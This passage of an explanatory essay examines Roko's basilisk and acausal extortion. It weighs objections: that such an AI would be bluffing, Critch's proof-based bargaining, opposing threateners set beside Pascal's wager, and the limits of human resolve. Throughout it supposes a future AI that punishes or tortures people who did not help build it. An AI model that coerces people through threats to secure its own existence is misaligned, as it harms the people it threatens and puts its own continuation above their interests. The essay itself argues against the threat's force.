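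A more careful version of the objection is that most of the AI's mind is irrelevant, because its choice might depend only on the short argument for punishing people, which a human can follow as well as an AI can. The human and the AI would then have to reach the same conclusion, like the calculators on Mars and Venus. But an AI could work through the argument to find out what people had concluded from it, and then act on other grounds. One could answer that if the AI is free to set the argument aside, the argument was unsound and the human was mistaken to accept it. That is true, but to know whether this AI will act on the argument, the human still has to rule out a bluff.

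In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch raises a different doubt about detailed models. He argues that distant civilisations would not need to simulate each other, since they could reach agreements with much less computing by writing out arguments or proofs about each other. Such a proof can avoid the endless loop of nested simulations, as FairBot's does. Alice would then need less computing power, perhaps less than that of a planet-sized brain. But she would still lack the premises for a proof, because FairBot's proofs rely on having the other program's code, and nobody has the code of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

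Critch doesn't use his argument to support Roko's. He thinks bargaining with a single partner is inefficient, and recommends asking what a great many civilisations would find acceptable, which he thinks resembles moral philosophy. These civilisations could also agree on norms and refuse certain kinds of trade. A blackmailer might then have to consider more than one target's reaction. Raemon finds this useful but says the topic isn't settled.

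### When a small effect might justify punishment

A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why the AI would need anyone to be confident, since punishing people might be worthwhile if it made them even slightly more likely to help create the AI.

The inequality allows this. Suppose that actually punishing people raises each person's chance of helping by one in a million, and that hardly anyone helps otherwise. Following through is worthwhile if one person's help is worth more than about a million times what the AI gives up to punish one person. A powerful AI might give up very little by punishing people, and it might value its own existence highly. But g is the value of one person's help, and that help will usually make little difference to whether or when the AI exists.

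The commenter also has to explain where the extra one in a million comes from. If a story about the AI frightens people, the AI benefits from their fear whether or not it punishes anyone. Only the additional compliance that comes from the threat being sincere counts in favour of punishment. If there is none, reducing the resources that punishment takes doesn't help, because the AI would still be using some for no gain.

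The effect could also be negative. If people expected an AI to torture those who hadn't helped, they might try to stop anyone from building it, like the mob that Roko said he would join. Then a would be smaller than b, and the AI would improve its chances of being built by being known not to punish anyone. One reader of *A few misconceptions* suggested threatening the AI in return, by saying he would build a rival out of spite unless it went out of its way to please him. He would face the same problem as Bob, since the AI would have to believe that he meant it.

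### Whether people could hold to a refusal

The LessWrong editors say that the best general response to blackmail appears to be a credible commitment never to give in. A program can have this policy written into its code, but a frightened person may not be able to keep to it, and someone who heard of the threat before thinking about policies may feel it is too late to commit to one. Another commenter on Raemon's post noted that understanding a decision theory is different from implementing it. A person can therefore agree that refusing is the best policy and still give in.

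This is a reasonable doubt about humans as refusers, but it doesn't remove the bluffing objection. In the table of thresholds, a person with little resolve has a high k, meaning she is likely to comply once convinced. If her model can't detect a bluff, even a k of 100% gives Bob no reason to punish her, because she would have complied with a bluffer just as readily. She may lose whatever she hands over without becoming any safer.

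Raemon doubts that distressed readers need more argument. He reports that a new user worried about such threats arrives on the forum roughly once a month, and that these users tend to respond to explanations by looking for an exception nobody has covered. He suggests exercise, sleep, time with friends and, if the worry persists, a therapist or psychiatrist.

### Threateners with opposite demands

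Another reply is that even if some future AI might punish people, it is unclear which AI you should obey. For any AI that would punish you for not helping it, you can imagine a rival that would punish you for helping, or one that would punish anyone who gives in to threats. If these possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out, and you gain nothing by helping any of these AIs.

People have made the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible reward outweighs anything you could lose by believing. They point out that a god who punishes believers is also conceivable. The comparison is common, and a journal article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, takes its title from it.

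Suppose that helping an AI costs you 1 and that punishment would cost you 1,000,000. Let p be the probability that an AI will punish you for not helping, and q the probability that one will punish you for helping. Helping is worthwhile when

(p − q) × 1,000,000 > 1

If p and q are both 1%, you lose 1 by helping and gain nothing. But if p is 1% and q is 0.99%, helping reduces your expected loss by 100. The imagined punishment is so severe that even this small difference between p and q outweighs the loss from helping.

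If helping one AI makes a rival less likely to exist, the rival has as much reason to punish you for helping as the first AI has to punish you for refusing. This answers people who take the threat seriously and say that p is larger because an AI has an obvious motive to encourage people to create it, while an AI that punishes its own helpers seems contrived. They also say that more people have thought of the AI that punishes refusal, so people might coordinate on it. Besides estimating p, you would have to know which of your actions helped which AI, and whether a reputation for giving in would attract other threateners.

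This shows only that nobody has a good reason to think p is larger than q. The two could still differ, which may not satisfy someone worried about a difference of one in a million. The bluffing objection is more useful here because it doesn't require p and q to be equal. Only AIs that would really carry out the punishment count towards p and q, and an AI has no reason to carry it out if a bluff would have worked equally well. The remaining AIs would punish people for some other reason, such as spite, and giving in to an imagined demand doesn't reliably protect anyone from them.

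Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he knew of further obstacles and was keeping them to himself, in case someone found a way around the one he had described. Nobody else can evaluate these unpublished arguments, so they add little to the case.

### When both parties are AIs

The obstacle to acausal extortion is largely what humans don't know. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what would happen once people had developed advanced AI, whether or not it shared human goals. An AI acting on humanity's behalf might be able to model distant agents well enough to trade with them, and they might be able to model it. It could then no longer rely on being unable to recognise real threats. It would need a policy for responding to them, and might have to choose that policy before it knew which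 threateners had already committed themselves.
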